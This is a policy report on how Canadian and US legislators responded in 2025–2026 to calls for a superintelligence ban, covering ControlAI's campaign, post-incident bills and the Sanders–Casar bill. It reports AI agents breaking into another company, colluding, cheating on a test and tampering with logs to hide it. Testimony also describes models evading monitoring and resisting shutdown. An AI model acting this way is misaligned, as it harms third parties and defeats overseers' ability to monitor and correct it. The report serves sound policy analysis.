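### Who brought the issue to Ottawa

ControlAI's claim that its work led to the Canadian hearings is plausible but hard to confirm. Its briefings in Canada began around August 2025, if lgonza's figure of about nine months is right. On 17 September, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) adopted the motion for the study. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had come out only the day before, so it is unlikely to have prompted the motion.

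Thériault told the hearing that he had proposed the study after reading the "Statement on Superintelligence", which "blew me away". But the Future of Life Institute published that statement five weeks after the committee adopted his motion, and the words he quoted about extinction come from the 2023 statement. ControlAI opens its briefings with the 2023 statement, which is consistent with its claim, but the statement was well known and Thériault did not mention ControlAI.

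ControlAI's staff later testified themselves, including Connor Leahy, its US director, who appeared before a Senate committee in April 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026). By then the group had greatly expanded its Canadian work with only one staff member in the country. According to its page on Canada, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months.

### The Canadian campaign for a prohibition

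In June 2026 ControlAI launched a public campaign in Canada with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, days before the federal government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They signed a much stronger text than British parliamentarians did. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority and urges the government to negotiate a "'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI".

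The text contains two of the four parts of MIRI's demand, the ban and verification. An international regime of this kind would normally need a treaty. The text sets no limit on present training runs and has no provision for countries that refuse to join. A supporter of the text could therefore favour letting Canadian companies train larger models while negotiations continued.

The signatories included the Liberal MP Judy Sgro, the Conservative MP Joël Godin and the senators Colin Deacon and Kim Pate. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election, so if ControlAI counted each of its MPs, most of the supporters came from one party. Even so, a parliamentary party endorsing an international prohibition goes further than individual members signing a request for regulation. It still counts as a remark on the four-step scale, because the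 signatories did not introduce a bill.

At the November hearing, Thériault said that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, planned to focus less on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. John Brassard, the committee's Conservative chairman, complained that it had asked Solomon to appear eight or nine times and still had no date.

It is unclear whether the government answered the June campaign directly. In September Canada joined about 20 countries in calling for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Supporting oversight does not commit Canada to negotiating a prohibition, and by then that summer's AI incidents had given governments other reasons to act.

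## Congress after the AI incidents of summer 2026

In May 2026 MIRI argued that policies with little support can gain it quickly after a crisis. Over the next four months, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. But the bipartisan bills covered audits, testing, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

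### What changed between June and September

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that at the start of June some Democrats wanted to work with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. That month Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause. Campaigners had been saying so for years, but politicians could now attribute the idea to a leading AI company.

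On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, which also gave members of Congress a real event to point to. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later described the incident to senators, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

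These agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity, but they had cooperated against their instructions and concealed it. Most politicians had previously seen such behavior only in small experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test. On 9 September Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their work. The letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

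AI company employees called for the option of a slowdown. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, published a statement saying that he barely looked at raw code any more and that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, roughly the figure that Scher and colleagues say would justify a halt. Samuel Marks said developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing less responsible rivals. An international agreement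 is meant to stop such a race, though neither man's reported remarks called for one.

### How members of both parties reacted

The members of Congress who called for urgent action after Coxon's resignation were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Mark Beall about red lines in 2025, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

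In the Senate, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the break-in. His letter to Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), mentioned that week's warnings from Anthropic researchers and said more experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI". Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed the speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of whom works for MIRI.

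Some members were not persuaded. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon, and added that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. ControlAI's García Martínez had advised campaigners not to open with extinction for much the same reason. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, because it would spare other members' staff the work of learning the subject.

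### Why the leaders held back

Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess and the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. One critic pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* called the chances of passing an AI safety law before the election remote.

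Leaders can extend a session for a subject they think urgent enough, so the calendar only partly explains the delay. Many Republicans also opposed new rules on principle, arguing that regulation would help China catch up. They had an alternative to legislation in the voluntary safety commitment that AI executives signed on 29 September, at a closed meeting attended by Johnson and Donald Trump. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". A leader who considered it sufficient had little reason to force a difficult vote.

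John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were linked to a draft AI safety bill that had reached an impasse by 11 September. Some Democrats had their own reasons to wait. Joe Morelle of New York called AI a top priority for "the next Congress", which his party hoped to control. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had not decided whether to create a special committee, and some of his colleagues disliked the idea because it might take work away from existing committees.

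### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee, which normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Altman declined to attend. Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill he had announced the day before, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He wanted the bill to state that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who uses an agent to commit crimes.

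Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it cannot do much about the extinction MIRI fears, because no court could compensate anyone afterward.

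Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that humans could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," explaining that one OpenAI model's reasoning was already partly unreadable in 2025 and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor such a system.

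Daniel Kokotajlo came closest to MIRI's concerns. He led the AI Futures Project and had previously worked on forecasting at OpenAI, but resigned after losing confidence in the company. In his spoken testimony, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate AI research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, companies would run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Their human staff would supervise at a distance, like a board of directors, and rely on the AI systems to explain what was happening.

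Kokotajlo gave three reasons why misaligned systems would become harder to detect. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking, so they could destroy evidence of their actions. He noted that the agents in the July incident had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

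He made two recommendations:

- much greater transparency about the AI industry, since METR had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises
- less computing power for AI research, which he said used about half of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic and might be cut to, for example, 10%

The second proposal would slow development, and Kokotajlo wanted the government to intervene because the companies' heads had endorsed the need to "pace the frontier" but had done little about it. The proposal is still far weaker than MIRI's halt. It would make a fivefold cut, from half to a tenth. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, better methods would make up for the cut in about eighteen months. The delay might be longer, because the cut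 would also slow the research that produces those methods. The proposal would bind American companies but no one in China.

Kokotajlo did not mention a treaty in his spoken testimony. He asked the senators for less than his organisation had proposed in July, which was to delay superintelligence until 2040. He called his two recommendations "immediate", and may have chosen them because Congress could adopt them without waiting for another government.

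The senators discussed China at length. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down would put America at a disadvantage if China didn't adopt similar limits. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. If he is right, the Chinese government might have its own reasons to accept limits.

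Peters had described almost exactly the problem that a verified agreement is supposed to solve, but neither Liu's account nor Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports any senator suggesting one. In June 2025 Beall had at least put the word "treaty" into a House committee's written record. Fifteen months later senators had much better evidence of danger, but most still asked what America should do by itself.

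### Four narrower bills

Sponsors from both parties supported four bills that would regulate or test advanced AI without banning it.

| Bill | Sponsors | Department in charge | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and two more from each party | Commerce | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
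| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran, joined in August by the Democrats George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs | Commerce | Sent to a House committee on 25 June 2026 |
| Risk evaluation bill | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

None of the four bills began as a response to OpenAI's disclosure, and two were introduced before it. The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from a larger draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The incident did make the bills seem more urgent. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass his bill "this year" because of the hacks, and Moran's reporting bill gained its first Democratic sponsor a month after the disclosure.

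The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely, and would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that an incident had occurred. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day. It could appeal, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

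The bill defines an incident as resistance to a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Because concealment alone is enough, the government could in principle act before anybody was hurt. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI might argue that the law would not have covered the best-known incident of the year. Others could reply that the exception would have ended once the agents reached another company's systems.

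Lieu's bill mentions neither superintelligence nor international agreements. Like Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain, it resembles the domestic half of MIRI's off switch, but it deals mainly with models that companies already offer to customers. MIRI also wants governments to be able to stop development.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the four, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. By MIRI's reasoning, the threshold should fall over time because training methods keep improving.

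Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Any developer of such a model would have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to assess them at least twice a year.

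These assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Their judgment would depend heavily on their own forecasts. An assessor who shared MIRI's view would reject any model that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, while one who thought extinction almost impossible might approve the same model. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), a forum user who had spoken with people involved in writing such bills, worried that some proposed conditions for assessors would exclude METR and Apollo Research. The heads of both organizations had just testified to the Senate.

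The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Of the provisions described here, this one comes closest to a halt. But the Secretary would have to make a finding against a particular developer, and other developers could continue. The bill's definitions and its rules on reporting and audits do not mention superintelligence or agreements with other countries.

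**The AI Incident Reporting Act.** Moran introduced this bill exactly a year after the hearing at which he questioned Beall, though nothing shows that Beall's answers prompted it. It would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. According to AllMind's short news summary, *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*, they would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts by models to evade human oversight. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious cases. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracking site, puts the maximum fine at $2 million per violation per day. The bill's stated purpose covers only reports from developers, not superintelligence or international agreements. The reports would still help any government that later had to decide whether to halt development.

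**The Hawley and Blumenthal bill** would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these could include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. The bill also asks the department to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. Its testing programme is American rather than international. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill at the September 2026 hearing.

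All four bills have reached the third step on this report's scale, and none has a known link to MIRI. They contain none of the four parts of MIRI's demand, although the reporting and audit rules would give American officials information they would need to verify an agreement. In November ethanelasky judged most pending AI bills "more modest than pacing or pausing" and considered the Sanders and Casar ban the only substantially more ambitious one. He mentioned MIRI's treaty as one of several competing ideas for larger-scale action, and urged campaigners to have something ambitious ready in case a worse incident created the political will for it.

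### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in November. In exit polls, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The question combined AI and data centres, so the result does not show how many of these voters were worried about superintelligence rather than electricity prices.

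AI then became an issue when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate's new majority. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men that the Senate was acting "too slowly". In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for independent evaluation of AI models and clear rules for companies. He also suggested a select committee, a temporary body devoted to one subject, and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control.

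Such a ban would forbid roughly what Beall called the red line in 2025, and it would overlap with MIRI's proposed limits on research. Hickenlooper only asked colleagues to consider it, so on the four-step scale his statement still counts as a remark. He did not say how anyone would enforce the ban, and he did not propose an agreement with other countries.

Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and stronger export controls, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also proposed a bipartisan joint committee of the Senate and House. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, similarly proposed a joint select committee. Its main reason was automated AI research, a threat it called "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". Gallego and Ben Ray Luján,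 a New Mexico Democrat, had already called for a bipartisan select committee in September.

A treaty involves export controls, model testing and diplomacy, subjects that existing committees divide among themselves. A joint committee could hear evidence on all three, but it would need time to hire staff and hold hearings, and it might give leaders a way to postpone decisions. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026), Baird proposed a commission that would include people from outside government, but wanted Congress to impose some requirements immediately rather than wait for the commission's findings.

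Hickok and Rotenberg were more concerned about secrecy. They urged the next leader not to repeat Schumer's 2023 decision to do much of the Senate's work on AI in private meetings, one of which Bourgon had attended. Public hearings would make it easier to see whether MIRI was influencing legislators. Members who praised its arguments privately would also have to decide whether to repeat them on the record.

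By early December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the incoming majority considered the rapid growth of AI a reason to act. The main bills were still pending. Any that have not become law when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

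## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence while most of Congress debated audits and emergency shutdowns. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the largest training runs and commit the United States to seeking an international ban. Sanders had publicly raised the idea of a treaty that spring.

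### Sanders's forum on international cooperation

On 30 April 2026 Sanders hosted a livestreamed forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". MIRI covered the forum in its newsletter and quoted only Sanders. He said one might expect countries facing such a threat to regulate AI "through an international treaty, like we did with nuclear weapons", but that as a senator he could state unequivocally that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

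This was a slight exaggeration, since Chuck Schumer had raised the subject at a Senate forum in 2023. But that forum was private, and when Mark Beall appeared before a House committee in 2025, no member asked about his treaty.

Sanders organised the forum himself, and it was not a committee hearing. Republicans controlled the Senate's committees. His statements there therefore count as a remark on the four-step scale. He ended by proposing to "take this issue all over the world and bring countries together", but he did not say what the treaty should contain. He gave nuclear weapons and pandemics as examples of past cooperation. Nuclear arms control is the closer precedent, because it required governments to give up something they wanted.

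### From announcement to bill

Press reports disagree about whether Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September. That day, his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced "forthcoming legislation" and linked to a short summary. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he had introduced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* correctly noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, and called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

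The sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September, while Chinese president Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it that day as "as-yet unnumbered". Sanders later filed it in the Senate, where it is numbered S. 5493, according to a link in a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A House member cannot cosponsor a Senate bill, so Casar would need a companion bill in the House. Press reports give no number for one and mention no other cosponsors or committee action.

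Sanders and Casar cited the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Jacob Coxon's warning cannot have prompted their announcement, which came five days before he resigned from Anthropic.

S. 5493 will lapse with the other pending bills when this Congress ends in January 2027. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on even milder rules. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that the sponsors wanted potential Democratic presidential candidates to take up the issue, and quoted Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

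### The sponsors' argument

Sanders and Casar argued that the law should hold AI companies to their own promises. Their September release quoted earlier commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause scaling its models if the technology outgrew its safeguards. The sponsors wrote that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. This is a good argument for a mandatory pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the companies had promised to stop only until adequate safeguards were in place.

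Sanders also objected to who was making the decisions, saying in the release that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than "the average food truck". In June Sanders had introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund. Public control matters much less to MIRI, which expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, regardless of who owns it. Sanders accepts that danger too, but his case for the bill would still appeal to voters who care mainly about the power of large companies.

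### How the definition changed

In September, Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence. Their summary published with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two tests, and a system that met either one would be illegal. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described the wording of the later text.

| | Summary of 3 September | Text of 23 September | MIRI draft |
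|---|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | Can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | None |
| Test of danger | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity |

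The word "match" would have made the ban far broader by extending it to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra met the definition of superintelligence that the sponsors were using at the time.

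The later wording avoids this problem, but human performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. A model might beat most adults at most written tasks and still do worse than a good engineer or doctor in their own work. The ban might already apply to some models that people use every day if the standard is the average adult, but if it is the best specialist, the ban would apply only to something much closer to what MIRI means by superintelligence.

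The second test now closely resembles the one in the MIRI draft and is just as hard to apply. The MIRI draft relies on limits on training computation because of this difficulty. Sanders and Casar rely partly on a computation threshold, but they would also ban any system that shows certain warning signs.

### The precursor characteristics

The bill calls these signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, who examined the text for Reason, writes that the term covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six examples. According to his article and Roll Call's, they include the ability to:

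- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these characteristics. The ban on deployment would also cover a company's internal use.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading existing AI models. For example, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A court might debate whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, without saying how much, and its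 sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, Anthropic would break the law just by keeping such a model on its own computers, and anyone who knowingly financed the model might break it too.

The ability to deceive is an even broader test. Most chatbots can bluff in a card game, so in some sense they can deceive humans, but this is weak evidence that they could overpower anyone.

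Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The new federal department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after making it safer. Removal might work for knowledge of biological weapons, but it would be much harder for the ability to automate AI research, which relies largely on the same programming and analysis skills that make a model useful to ordinary customers.

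Schlangen is right about the wording. If Sanders and Casar want to take today's best models out of use, Casar's assurances are misleading. If they don't, they need to narrow the list. They could ban a characteristic only once it reaches a stated level, or exempt existing models, as the MIRI draft does. Read literally, the American bill treats existing AI more harshly than MIRI would.

### Penalties

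Individuals who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the release calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, in which a person knowingly disregards a serious risk, as well as deliberate ones. A researcher who trained a large new model knowing that it might show one of the listed characteristics could therefore be prosecuted. But limiting the law to deliberate violations would weaken it badly, because few developers set out to build a model that deceives people or hacks into computers. A clearer list of characteristics would reduce the unfairness more than changing the standard of guilt would.

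### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The MIRI draft prohibits training at 10²⁴ operations, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on audits and reports begin at 10²⁶. Under the bill, a company could still train a model with up to two and a half times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which the MIRI draft would not allow.

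A fixed threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a company that stayed just under the limit could, after a little over two years, train a model as capable as one that would have needed 10²⁶ operations at the start. Matching abilities that a larger model had already reached might take only about seven months, at the faster rate MIRI's governance team suggested in December 2025. The ban on systems that can automate research would slow this progress, but the sponsors' summary, unlike the MIRI draft, does not restrict research by people.

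According to Stan, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use.

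None of these conditions for ending the pause requires anyone to have solved alignment. A president who disliked the pause could quickly appoint officials and have them write permissive rules. If an unsympathetic Congress refused to fund the department, the pause might last for years, though its sponsors did not promise that. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending its halt, such as a long record of success in alignment research, are much harder to meet, but unlike the bill's, they concern the danger itself.

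The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended, and the sponsors call it permanent. A permanent ban goes further than MIRI's draft treaty, which would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely.

The department would also supervise the "destruction of artificial superintelligence". This provision makes sense for a system that meets the bill's definition but is still under control. By MIRI's reasoning, it would be useless against a real superintelligence. In a memo listed among its autumn posts, MIRI rejects the idea that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue AI, because such agents will probably soon be able to operate without human help.

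### How much of MIRI's demand the bill contains

| Part | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Permanent, under US law | In every country that joins, until superintelligence is safe to build |
| Present halt | Temporary US pause on training at 10²⁵ operations or more | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed from 10²², and limits on research |
| Verification | A US department monitors American companies | Chip tracking, inspections and checks on chip use |
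| Enforcement against states that stay out | Export controls | Measures from trade restrictions to military strikes |

The bill therefore contains a full domestic ban, a temporary and weaker version of the halt, and one of MIRI's tools against other countries. Brad Sherman's bill and the four bipartisan bills contain none of the four parts.

The bill's largest gap is international verification. The sponsors' summary does not mention tracking chips, even in the United States. About 320 Nvidia H100 processors, which would have cost roughly $10 million in 2025, could reach the bill's threshold by running at half their peak speed for a year. Criminal penalties would probably deter a large American company, whose employees could report it. But penalties would not help the US government find out what a data centre in another country is doing.

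The bill leaves that problem to negotiation. It would make the pursuit of international agreements against superintelligence US policy, and would require the Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department to seek them. Congress can require officials to seek an agreement, but it cannot make a president sign a treaty or China accept one. A president opposed to an agreement could hold a few unproductive meetings and claim to have complied.

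The bill would also have the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards, whereas MIRI's draft would bind the United States and China at the same time.

### Who supports the bill

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune. Like the former general Jack Shanahan, he thought the possibility of extinction was serious enough to justify precautions, though he did not predict it.

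Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, held a view closer to MIRI's. He said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", and supported a ban on developing superintelligence "for the foreseeable future". He said he was not speaking for his employer.

These endorsements matter because both men work for companies that the bill would restrict, but they do not show that most of the men's colleagues agree. According to MIRI, more than a thousand AI company employees had joined calls for a potential slowdown, which is a much smaller request than a permanent ban. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had asked for more government oversight, which is a smaller request than a slowdown.

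Sanders also looked for allies outside his party. In September he attended an AI conference alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser who had joined him in opposing data centres. Bannon holds no elected office, and press reports name no Republican in Congress who supports the bill.

### What the ban would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that Robert Atkinson founded, criticised the bill on the day of the announcement, nearly three weeks before the text appeared. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said that more capable systems could speed up medical discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

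Casar's reply that most AI could continue only partly answers Castro's objection. Specialised medical systems trained below the threshold could go ahead if they had none of the listed characteristics. But some of the benefits Castro described might come from the large general-purpose models that the bill would pause, and the public would have to wait for those benefits or do without them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss in the MIRI draft and argue that avoiding extinction is worth it. In the statement, Castro does not weigh the risk of extinction against the lost benefits, so it will persuade mainly people who already consider the risk small.

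### Would a domestic pause help China?

Some people, including some in the technology industry, told Casar that the United States should not impose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". At the Senate's September hearing, Joni Ernst also objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

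In his reply, he explains why the government should set the limits, but not what would happen if Chinese companies kept training larger models. If the American pause lasted longer than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues think it would gain, a Chinese company might take the lead, and the world would be little safer.

The sponsors could give better answers. The bill would use export controls to hold other countries back, and according to David Feith's figures, Huawei produces only a small fraction of the AI computing capacity that the United States does. Chinese companies that caught up with American models could therefore find it hard to go far beyond them, although smuggled chips would help. A pause might also make an American offer to negotiate more credible. Sanders urged Donald Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence.

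The objection is still strong against a long pause without a treaty, and the bill sets no maximum length. A short pause would harm the United States less but would also leave less time to negotiate. Congress could reduce the problem by tying the pause to progress in talks with China, for example by requiring a vote to renew it after six months.

### The case for a more measured approach

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He said "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal that would "end the reckless competition".

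Steinhauser thus wanted a verified agreement, which the bill leaves for later, and declined to support the domestic ban that Sanders and Casar wanted. MIRI wants both. A deal between two rival governments may be at least as ambitious as an American law, but it would address the objection about China because each country would stop only if the other did.

When Sanders unveiled the bill, he explained his impatience with gradual measures by saying that a driver speeding towards a cliff should do more than slow down: "You hit the brakes." The comparison is persuasive to anyone who believes the danger is near. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that companies will learn to control it, could reasonably prefer testing and incident reports for now. But gradual measures would not help if superintelligence arrived before Congress had finished adopting them, and Congress had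 not passed even the narrower bills by early December.

### Was MIRI involved?

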